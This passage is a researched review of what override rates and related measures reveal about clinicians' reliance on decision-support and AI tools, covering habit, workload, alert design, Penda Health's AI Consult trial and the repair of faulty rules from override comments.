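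The method then measures how many correct answers are lost to each problem. The software alone would have been right in 900 cases and the doctor alone in 860. Together they were right in 924. Someone who always picked the better of the two answers would have been right in 960, so the doctor could have added at most 60 correct cases to the software's total.

If she had accepted the software's answer in the same number of disagreements, 76, but chosen them perfectly, she would have been right in 936 cases. The 24 cases between 936 and 960 are her *reliance loss*, the correct answers she missed by following the software too seldom. The 12 between 924 and 936 are her *discrimination loss*, the correct answers she missed by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the possible gain, here 40% and 20%. Encouraging her to follow the software more often addresses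 the reliance loss, but to reduce the discrimination loss she needs help recognising when the software is wrong.

The ceiling of 960 is correct only if the information in each case is enough to identify the right answer. For real patients it often isn't, so this kind of calculation can overstate how much a clinician has lost. Guo and colleagues also describe a way to estimate a lower ceiling by grouping similar cases.

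In an earlier experiment, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Analyzed with the framework, the results showed that participants relied on the AI more than was optimal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. If the same is true of a hospital's clinicians, a campaign to raise or lower their override rate would leave most of the problem unaddressed.

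### What ordinary logs can supply

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) compares several of these measures. Its "agreement fraction" is the share of final decisions that match the system's advice, which can be calculated without knowing the person's first answer. When every output is either accepted or overridden, it equals 1 minus the override rate. Its "switch fraction" counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the system's advice. When there are two possible answers, it equals the reliance level.

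| Measure | Needs the correct answer | Needs the clinician's prior judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate or agreement fraction | No | No |
| h and f | Yes | No |
| Switch fraction or reliance level | No | Yes |
| Weight of advice | No | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary log supplies only the measures in the top row. Drug alerts are a partial exception because the doctor enters her order before the alert appears. The order records what she intended, and the alert fires because that order conflicts with a rule. An analyst who also has reviewers' verdicts on the alerts can therefore estimate both measures that Schemmer and colleagues propose.

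In the chart review in Seoul's emergency department, physicians overrode 340 of 354 inappropriate alerts, a relative self-reliance of 96%, and followed 13 of 28 appropriate ones, a relative AI reliance of 46%. Because every alert is a disagreement, these figures equal h and 1 − f. The 46% is imprecise because it is based on only 28 alerts. The orders may also not be fully independent judgements, since a doctor who expects the software to catch mistakes may check less before she orders.

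AI recommendations and drafted notes usually arrive before the clinician has recorded a decision. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study that followed an experiment with an AI system, some physicians said they started from the system's recommendation. Many others preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it. An acceptance in the log doesn't show which approach the physician took.

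Asking clinicians to commit to an answer first would fill the gap, but it also changes what they do. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. The effect was particularly strong among physicians when a language model's explanation came first. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people may become attached to their first answer, which could partly explain why participants in the study so rarely switched to correct advice.

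Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence of steps, such as asking participants for a first answer before showing them the output. Over-reliance could be worse in hospitals where the output appears immediately.

A hospital could instead hide the output in a random share of cases and compare decisions made with and without it. This would show how much the software changes decisions on average, but not which ones it changed. Clinicians would not need to give a first answer before seeing the output. The method would be acceptable only where withholding the advice carries little risk. Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead using cases people solved without AI to build a model that predicts what they would have decided alone.

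### Physicians with an AI that was wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) is the most direct recent test of physicians with faulty AI. It reports two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

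Recovery did not depend on the labels. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group of patients.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients treated, labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
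| Patients treated, labelled barely sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, labelled highly sensitive | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, labelled barely sensitive | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues collected no prior judgements, so their data can't show any physician's relative self-reliance. But the labels were unrelated to the patients' outcomes, so the treatment gaps of 34 and 41 percentage points are good evidence that the labels influenced the decisions. The physicians also had evidence against the labels but made little use of it.

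These figures also show how an override rate can mislead. The AI did not say whether to treat. An analyst who read "highly sensitive" as advice to treat and "barely sensitive" as advice not to would conclude that physicians overrode 33% of the advice in the first experiment and 29% in the second.

When the drug worked, the advice not to treat was wrong, and physicians overrode it 56% of the time, compared with 11% for the correct advice to treat. When the drug was useless, the advice to treat was wrong, and physicians overrode it only 22% of the time, compared with 37% for the correct advice not to treat. Physicians behaved in much the same way in both experiments, treating most patients when advised to treat and fewer when advised not to, so their apparent skill at spotting errors depended on whether the drug worked.

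Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been reasonable. Physicians are trained to follow tested classification systems, and here they had no knowledge of the disease to check the AI against. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. These reasons justify relying on the labels for the early patients better than they justify the final ratings. By then each physician had seen 60 outcomes, yet the average physician still rated a useless drug as moderately effective.

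### A comparison that ranked answers

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, the June 2026 comparison introduced earlier, reports over-reliance figures that look like 1 − h but mean something different. For each of 315 cases, drawn largely from examinations and textbooks, three physicians ranked three answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. One answer came from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, with its search and calculation tools on (the agentic version), one from o3 with the tools off, and one from GPT-4o, an older model. Only first place counted as trust.

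| | Agentic o3 | o3 without tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked first | 154 of 315 | 101 of 315 |
| Wrong answers ranked first ("over-reliance") | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Right answers ranked lower ("aversion") | 4.6% | 52.9% |

Physicians ranked exactly one answer first in every case. If all three answers were wrong, the one ranked first still counted as over-reliance, even if the physician would have used none of them on a patient. If two were right, one of them had to count as aversion, so the 52.9% may include many right answers that physicians liked only slightly less than another right answer. The study can show which system physicians preferred, but its percentages don't measure how often physicians would follow wrong advice or reject right advice.

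Physicians clearly preferred the agentic version, which was also more accurate, but nearly a third of the agentic answers they ranked first were wrong. The correctness labels were also generous, because each model could name up to five answers and another language model marked the response as correct if any of them matched the reference.

### Explanations and signals of reliability

Developers often add explanations hoping that clinicians will catch more errors. Experiments that separate right from wrong advice give mixed support for this, and most didn't test clinicians. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 lay participants to identify fake hotel reviews, with half of the AI's advice wrong. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 71.9% without the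 highlights and 69.5% with them. The explanations seem to have helped participants accept right advice but not reject wrong advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on more than one kind of data, found a similar pattern. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the paper, its results should not be read as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

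Some explanations make people more likely to follow advice whether or not it is correct. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on case features, and reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A hospital that added such examples would probably see fewer overrides, including fewer of the overrides it needed.

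Information about where a system tends to fail may improve decisions more than a statement of its overall accuracy. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Gurney, Wang and colleagues, describes a controlled study in which 272 participants received one of five kinds of information about an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy, which is the most common practice, did not improve their decisions.

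Discrimination loss could explain this. A clinician can use overall accuracy to judge how often to follow the software, but the record on similar cases helps her decide when. The article draws lessons for clinical software from these results, and a trial showing physicians such records for their own patients would test whether those lessons hold.

### Self-reported trust and observed reliance

Tun and colleagues describe accepting or disputing a recommendation as a passive indicator of trust. If this is right, clinicians who say they trust a system more should also follow it more. Few studies have checked this by measuring both in the same clinicians.

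In their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked physicians to rate the reliability of the AI's classification after treating the patients. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5. Physicians who rated it higher were no more influenced by the labels in their treatment decisions (p = 0.84), and general attitudes towards AI made no significant difference either. Vinas and colleagues had predicted that both would matter, and they suggest that physicians may hold automatic attitudes that a questionnaire does not measure. They dropped both measures from the second experiment, so the result rests on 105 physicians and, for reliability, on a single question.

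A sample of that size could easily miss a weak relationship, but it should have revealed one as strong as the correlation of 0.425 that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Even in that study, which does not describe its participants as clinicians, stated reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

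Schemmer and colleagues found a much weaker link among their lay participants. People who trusted the AI more switched to correct advice more often and kept their own correct answers less often, but the standardised coefficients were only 0.06 and −0.05, where 1 would be a very strong relationship. In this experiment, more trust therefore improved one part of appropriate reliance and worsened the other.

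The ranking study reports a stronger correlation, 0.608, between its three physicians' "cognitive" trust in the agentic model's reasoning and their "behavioural" trust in its answer. But both measures are the same person's opinions of the same output, not actions. The simulation with planted errors in drafted replies observed actions, but it included too few sceptics for a comparison.

Some studies record clinicians' decisions but measure trust by questionnaire. Lu's library entry *Clinical decision support* describes a 2023 experiment by Naiseh and colleagues in which medical professionals confirmed or rejected prescriptions with the help of AI recommendations, some correct and some incorrect. The entry lists the experiment's measure of trust as self-reported. The most useful addition to this evidence would be for experiments with this design to report each clinician's decisions alongside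 their self-reported trust.

So far, there is little evidence that a clinician's override rate shows how much she trusts a system. Even if trust strongly affected h and f, her rate would also depend on how many of the outputs she received were wrong. Two doctors who trust the system equally could have very different override rates because the software makes more errors on one doctor's patients.

### Claims that each kind of record can support

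| Record | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate alone | "Clinicians rejected 8.75% of outputs this quarter, down from 20%" | "Clinicians trust the system more" |
| Rate and correctness labels | "Clinicians followed 20% of the wrong outputs and rejected 5% of the right ones" | "The system led clinicians into those errors" |
| Rate and prior judgements | "Clinicians changed their decision in 48% of disagreements" | "The changes were improvements" |
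| Rate, labels and prior judgements | "Clinicians gave up a right answer in 10% of the cases where the system wrongly disagreed" | "They did so because they trusted it" |

The override rate alone can still show that something has changed. A sudden fall after an update is a good reason to review a sample of accepted outputs, where any new over-reliance would appear. A hospital that can add only one kind of record to its log should usually choose correctness labels over prior judgements, because wrong outputs that clinicians follow harm patients whether or not the clinicians would have made the same mistake alone.

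Prior judgements matter more when the hospital decides how to respond to those errors. If clinicians changed a right answer after seeing the advice, the hospital could change when or how the software presents it. If they were wrong from the start, hiding the advice until they had decided would not have helped. Neither kind of record shows why a clinician kept or changed her answer, which can depend on habit and workload as well as trust.

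## Causes of overrides and acceptances other than trust

An override rate can change even if clinicians' trust in the system doesn't. Possible causes include habit, workload, alert design, irrelevant alerts, the patient, the clinician's skill, how the clinic pays clinicians, and pressure from managers.

### Habit

Baysari and colleagues argued in *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) that researchers who judge alerts by their override rate assume that clinicians read them and find them irrelevant. They thought this unlikely for clinicians who receive too many alerts. A doctor who has closed the same alert hundreds of times may start to close it as soon as it appears, with little conscious intention. Her override then doesn't show what she thinks of the advice, because she hasn't formed an opinion of it.

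This argument came from watching and interviewing physicians. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, using log data from a hospital campus in Singapore. They followed a single alert from its introduction in March 2017 to December 2018. The alert warned of infection when a physician opened the record of a patient who had had a urinary catheter for a long time. The physician could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or click "dismiss". A dismissed alert came back the next time the physician opened the record.

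The 1,152 physicians dismissed 91.2% of the 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13.2% in under one. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds for a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds for her 60th. Nobody can read a warning about infection and reconsider a catheter in one second, so the dismissals in under one second are good evidence that physicians did not read those alerts. A two-second dismissal of the 60th alert is weaker evidence, because the physician may recognise the text and already know her answer.

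Wang and colleagues also gave each physician a habit score and updated it after every alert:

new score = old score + α × (response − old score)

A physician's habit score moves a fraction α of the way toward 1 each time she dismisses an alert, and the same fraction of the way toward 0 when she responds in any other way. A higher α means the habit forms faster. With α at 0.1, a physician who starts at 0 and dismisses her first three alerts has scores of 0.10, 0.19 and then 0.27. When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, her odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α.

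The score is a running average of past dismissals, so the result means that physicians who had recently dismissed the alert tended to dismiss it again. Either habit or a lasting reason could produce that pattern. For example, a junior doctor who leaves catheter decisions to the surgical team will deliberately dismiss every alert about the team's patients. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* lists deferring to another physician among the common themes in comments from clinicians who overrode the blood pressure alert. The Singapore software also increased the number of such dismissals because it repeated each alert until a physician answered it, and the average patient set off about 35 alerts.

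The evidence on seniority is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that doctors from interns to senior specialists took similar times to dismiss alerts, but they cite an earlier study by Baysari and colleagues in which senior doctors read 17% of their alerts and junior doctors 78%. In the Seoul emergency department that Yoo and colleagues studied, faculty overrode 55.9% of alerts and residents 64.2%. Experience may make doctors quicker to dismiss alerts in some hospitals, but it doesn't reliably raise their override rate.

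### Workload and repetition

Busy clinicians have less attention for each alert, and clinicians who keep seeing the same alert have less reason to read it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these effects among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Their data covered 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts from 2010 to mid-2013.

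Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. How many patients or visits clinicians had made no clear difference to how often they accepted reminders.

Low acceptance may also cause some of the repetition. A clinician who accepts a vaccine reminder and gives the vaccine won't see that reminder at the next visit, but one who ignores it probably will. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages, which can't show how much of the relationship runs in each direction.

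Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that acceptance did not decline over time. A decline would be expected if clinicians simply became less responsive as they got used to alerts. Other hospitals have seen declines, including one in a study Ancker and colleagues cite, where clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Cha and colleagues found that override rates at their Seoul hospital rose more over 18 months among doctors who received more alerts. Differences in how often each alert appears may explain some of the disagreement, since clinicians have little chance to form a habit around a yearly vaccine reminder.

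Time of day also matters, though perhaps not much in an ordinary clinic. Viswanadham and colleagues found that New York primary care clinicians, who saw an average of 6.5 alerts per visit, were slightly less likely to act on alerts later in the working day (adjusted ratio 0.97).

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), an October summary of a *Nature Medicine* paper, reports a much larger effect in an emergency department trial. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units over four weeks. Physicians in one unit could use SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% during the study.

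Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open the software by 28%. A physician with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of her shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later. Yesil blames shift fatigue for the overall fall in use. But hours on shift reset with each shift, so fatigue within shifts can't by itself explain a decline over four weeks. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have decided that the system didn't save them time. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

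An override rate could miss this collapse in use. If an override requires a physician to have seen the advice, then a physician who never opens an output hasn't overridden it. Physicians in the trial were more likely to use the system for radiology consultations, which suggests they chose cases where they expected it to help. If tired physicians open only the outputs they expect to follow, the override rate will fall as they abandon the software. To detect this, a hospital needs to record how many of the available outputs clinicians open during each hour of a shift.

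### How the software presents an alert

Changing the text around a warning can change how often doctors override it, even if the rule and its advice stay the same. In *Design and Evaluation of Trust–Eliciting Cues in Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, Chattopadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2018) compared an existing interaction alert with ten redesigned versions. Some added an endorsement by the head of department, with or without figures on harm to patients at the hospital. Others showed the physician's own prescribing history or presented the warning as advice from colleagues.

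In a survey, 52 physicians read two medical scenarios and rated how likely they were to continue the order after each version of the alert. Another 18 physicians then prescribed drugs for six simulated patients. Each patient triggered a different version of the alert, in random order, while a task on a second screen imitated ward interruptions.

Physicians in the simulation were less likely to override alerts that offered colleagues' advice, drew on earlier prescribing, or combined an expert's endorsement with hospital data. An endorsement without data could backfire because some physicians found it condescending. The researchers had invented the expert and the figures, so the redesigned alerts can't have worked by giving more accurate advice.

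Chattopadhyay and colleagues call these additions "trust-eliciting cues", and they may well have worked through trust, though not necessarily trust in the software. A doctor who cancels an order after reading that her head of department supports the warning may trust him, or may not want to defy him on the record. The version with hospital figures also gave physicians a new argument, so it tested more than presentation. The simulation included only 18 physicians, so the size of any effect on a real ward is uncertain.

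Timing is also part of presentation. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One said they opened a chart "with a very specific goal" and that updating the patient's resuscitation status wasn't a priority then. The Singapore catheter alert also appeared when clinicians opened a chart, so bad timing could explain some of the dismissals that look like habit.

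When a hospital installs a redesigned alert, the override rate should change suddenly that day for most clinicians. An analyst can look for this change if the version recorded with each alert also covers its layout.

### Who the patient is

Clinicians might respond differently to the same alert depending on the patient's race or sex. Viswanadham and colleagues looked for this in their New York data on 258,254 patients. Before adjusting for which alert appeared and which clinician saw it, they found that clinicians acted slightly less often on alerts about Black patients than on those about White patients (a ratio of 0.98), more often on alerts about Asian and Hispanic patients, and less often on alerts about women than on those about men (0.94). After the adjustment, they found no significant difference by race.

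The software showed different alerts for different groups, which can produce a gap in how often clinicians act on alerts even if they respond without bias. Compared with preventive care alerts, screening alerts were far more common for women than for men (a relative risk ratio of 12), and clinicians acted on them less often. Suppose clinicians act on 20% of preventive alerts and 5% of screening alerts, whoever the patient is. If screening alerts make up 10% of men's alerts and 40% of women's, and the rest are preventive, clinicians act on 18.5% of men's alerts and 14% of women's.

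Viswanadham and colleagues also estimated how much of each difference came from exposure to different alerts. The results for sex suggest that exposure mattered more than any direct difference in response. The results for race are much less reliable. One estimate corresponds to an odds ratio of about 10²⁸, and the researchers warn that the model may be unstable. They write in the abstract that some effects are consistent with interpersonal bias, but the adjusted comparison gives little support for racial bias in how clinicians responded. Because that comparison is an average, it can't rule out bias among some clinicians.

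Override rates also vary with how ill the patient is. Yoo and colleagues found that physicians overrode 57.1% of alerts about the most severely ill emergency patients and 68.6% of those about the least ill. Physicians may read alerts more carefully when a patient is in danger, or the alerts may fit such patients better. In either case, if a department starts to receive sicker patients, its override rate could fall without any change in its staff's attitudes.

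### Coaching and ranking at Penda Health

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when managers tried to get clinicians to act on an AI system's warnings. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. Between January 30 and April 18, 2025, it gave 57 of 106 clinicians at 15 clinics AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda chose these clinicians at random within each clinic. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

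AI Consult checked the record whenever a clinician finished a section such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which she could open or ignore. Red meant a safety-critical problem and opened a pop-up that she had to acknowledge before continuing. She could then change her decision or keep it. Any change triggered another check, which would probably return yellow or green if she had fixed the problem.

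The tool ran silently for the other 49 clinicians and logged the colours it would have shown, giving Penda a comparison that ordinary override logs lack.

Penda's managers tracked the *left in red* rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one section was red. It began at 35% to 40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so the visible warnings were making little difference. Managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and started a campaign on March 1. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians every week, and managers discussed cases in which a red alert had improved care. Clinicians also received their own left in red rates and their rankings among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

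Greater trust could have contributed to this fall, but Penda had also changed the working conditions. Early in the rollout, the software was so slow that its advice often came too late, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers told clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the drugs. Clinicians who know that their manager will see their ranking also have a reason to clear a red alert, whether or not they agree with it. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a visit left in red could mean that the clinician didn't see the alert, didn't read it or chose not to act on it.

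Clinicians with the tool also started to avoid red alerts. The share of their visits with an initial red output fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Both the numerator and the denominator of an override rate had therefore changed. The rough calculation in the table uses the midpoint of the starting range and assumes that every visit that ended in red also started in red.

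| Per 100 visits with the tool | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started in red (denominator) | 45 | 35 |
| Left in red (numerator) | 37.5 | 20 |
| Left in red as a share of those that started in red | 83% | 57% |

If clinicians had kept leaving 83% of initial reds unresolved, the fall in initial reds from 45 to 35 would alone have lowered the left-in-red rate from 37.5% to about 29%. By this estimate, nearly half the improvement came from clinicians setting off fewer alerts, and the rest came from their resolving a larger share of them.

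An override rate can rise as clinicians learn from a system. Suppose 45 of 100 visits start in red, and clinicians fix ten and leave 35, for an override rate of 78%. If they then learn to avoid the ten mistakes they used to fix, only 35 visits start in red. Clinicians leave all 35, so the override rate rises to 100%, although care has improved and nobody has become more sceptical of the system.

Korom and colleagues interpret the fall in initial red alerts as learning. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts, for example by entering vital signs, since leaving them out triggered one. Independent physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool after the campaign began. This suggests some of the improvement was real. But like the tool, they assessed only the written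 record, and pairs of them agreed weakly on whether it contained an error (kappas from 0.22 to 0.29).

Clinicians also varied widely around the average. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. Among clinicians with the highest rates, the rates rose towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged. A rate of zero isn't necessarily ideal, since it requires a clinician to satisfy every red alert, including the wrong ones. The physician reviewers found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis, compared with 21% of those left in green.

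### The two deaths and the later trial

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have access to the tool. The tool had produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. The tool recommended rechecking the infant's breathing and giving oxygen.

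In the infant's case, the paper states, "It is unclear whether these alerts were acknowledged or seen by the clinician". Penda had not yet begun to track acknowledgements, and red alerts did not appear reliably. The paper counts this case among three in which the tool's guidance, if seen or heeded, "would likely have averted or reduced harm". It describes both deaths as "potentially preventable with correct AI Consult use" and reports no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

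Korom and colleagues say that some clinicians ignored critical alerts, and they call for more trust in AI recommendations. The infant's case does little to support that remedy, because the visit would count as left in red whether the clinician rejected the advice or the alert never reached the screen. Coaching clinicians to trust the tool wouldn't help in the second case.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same tool, which began four days after the first study ended and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included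 1, meaning no difference. The trial found no safety problem and no clear benefit on this measure, so researchers shouldn't treat better compliance with alerts as evidence of better outcomes.

For the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is therefore 23% if partial compliance counts as acceptance and 80% if it counts as an override.

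The experts judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians rejected all of the advice in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed at least part of it. Agweyu and colleagues report these totals without the clinicians' reasons. A clinician may have acted on the part of an alert that was quick to address, or lacked the time or equipment for the rest, and neither would mean she distrusted the alert.

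### Checks that separate the causes

The easiest way to check whether a clinician read an alert is to measure how long it stayed on screen, which requires logging only when it opened and closed. If she overrides an alert very quickly the first time she sees it, she almost certainly didn't consider it. For alerts she knows well, an analyst can compare her times for routine and dangerous warnings. If she spends two seconds on each, she probably isn't reading either. Long times are harder to interpret, because she may have been doing something else, such as talking on the phone.

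An analyst can look for the effect of workload by comparing the same clinician's responses to the first and sixth alerts of a visit, or in the first and last hours of a shift. Her trust in the system is unlikely to drop every afternoon and recover overnight, so a repeated rise in overrides late in the shift probably reflects workload. But if the software shows the most serious alerts first, clinicians will have good reason to override more of the later ones. Software could remove this problem by randomizing the order of alerts within each severity tier.

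Comparing clinicians helps narrow down the possible causes of overrides. In Singapore, differences between physicians accounted for about 72% of the variation in dismissals that the model left unexplained. In New York, nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as physicians, although both rates were below 1%. If almost everyone overrides an alert, the hospital should first examine the alert's content and timing. If a few clinicians account for most of the overrides, their patients, habits and attitudes are more likely causes, and the hospital will have to talk to them to find out which.

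Interviews can uncover reasons that logs don't record. Some participants in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts. This is a lack of trust, but in a log it would look just like habit. Clinicians can't reliably explain clicks they made without thinking, so interviewers should ask about particular recent alerts.

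Researchers can vary one cause at a time by testing clinicians on simulated patients for whom the correct answer is known. If some alerts are right and others wrong, a clinician acting from habit should dismiss both kinds quickly and at about the same rate, whereas one who reads the alerts should reject more of the wrong ones. Researchers can then randomly assign some clinicians a heavier workload or an endorsed version of the alert, or change only the patient's race or sex.

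## Using override records to repair, tune and train systems

Override records can help a hospital improve its software even if they are poor evidence of trust. Some uses require the hospital to assume more about clinicians' judgement than others. To repair a faulty rule, it only has to treat a clinician's objection as worth checking. To hide alerts that clinicians usually ignore, it has to assume those alerts had little value. To train an AI system on overrides, it has to assume that clinicians who reject a recommendation usually know better than the system.

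### Finding faulty rules from comments

A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, noticed that some override comments were angry. Several of the angry clinicians turned out to be right about the alert. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then tested whether such comments could be used to find broken rules systematically (*Cranky comments*, 2018).

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more typed comments. For each of these 120 rules, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. The reviewer classed a rule as broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic, and as improvable if the rule worked as written but did not account for an important fact in the chart.

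The review found 62 broken rules and 13 that could be improved, together 26.6% of active rules. The true share is probably higher, because nobody examined the rules with few comments. But a rule was classed as broken if it misfired even once, so the figure doesn't mean a quarter of the alerts were wrong.

The comments often helped to find the cause. One rule warned doctors when a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium result. Doctors objected that the result was there and was normal. The rule was misfiring when the laboratory had entered text instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the repair, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug list put carvedilol in a different class. One user's comment on that alert, "you are stupid",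 had no clinical content but did point to a broken rule.

Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways of choosing which rules to check first. They ranked rules by how often clinicians commented on them, by the share of comments containing words or punctuation listed as signs of frustration, and by the share that a Naive Bayes classifier flagged. This simple statistical model had learned from hand-labelled comments which words suggest a problem. The last row of the table gives the results expected from a random order.

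| Ranking method | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | Chance of ranking a faulty rule above a sound one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of comments | 5 | 8 | 14 | 49% |
| List of "cranky" words | 8 | 16 | 24 | 72% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 74% |
| Random order | About 6 | About 12 | About 19 | 50% |

The number of comments did not help, perhaps because clinicians also comment on rules that work correctly, for example to explain that the patient is going home that day. The word list did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work. But the team built the list from the same hospitals' comments, so it might do worse elsewhere. The 120 rules had received about 55 comments a day, averaging 25 characters each, so the hospital group, Partners, decided that its staff could read them all. It started sending its decision support team a daily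 email with the cranky comments highlighted.

Reading every comment is harder at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where clinicians left 85,886 in a year. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had GPT-4 summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts, who didn't know who had written each summary, rated GPT-4's summaries more complete than those of two physicians (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and equally accurate. Such summaries should help a hospital see the common reasons for overrides. They are less suited to finding faults, because a list of main reasons may leave out the one comment in 500 that reveals a broken rule.

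Comments are useful only where clinicians write them. At the Riyadh hospitals described earlier, about one override in a thousand had a readable explanation. A rule that has stopped working also gets no comments, because clinicians never see its alert. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that such failures are particularly difficult to detect.

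### Screening alerts by override counts

A hospital with few comments can start from the number of overrides. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues did this in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) for about 1,500 different alerts at Mayo Clinic hospitals, leaving out drug interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides between January and June 2023. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff discussed why people overrode them, and smaller groups then investigated an alert the panel couldn't explain.

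That alert told nurses and other staff when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. The technical group found no error in the logic and no recent change to the rule. However, the hospitals had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The alert also went to bedside nurses, many of them new, who considered this kind of surveillance the infection control team's job. The investigators recommended sending it silently to that team instead. They give no figures from after the change, so its effect is unknown.

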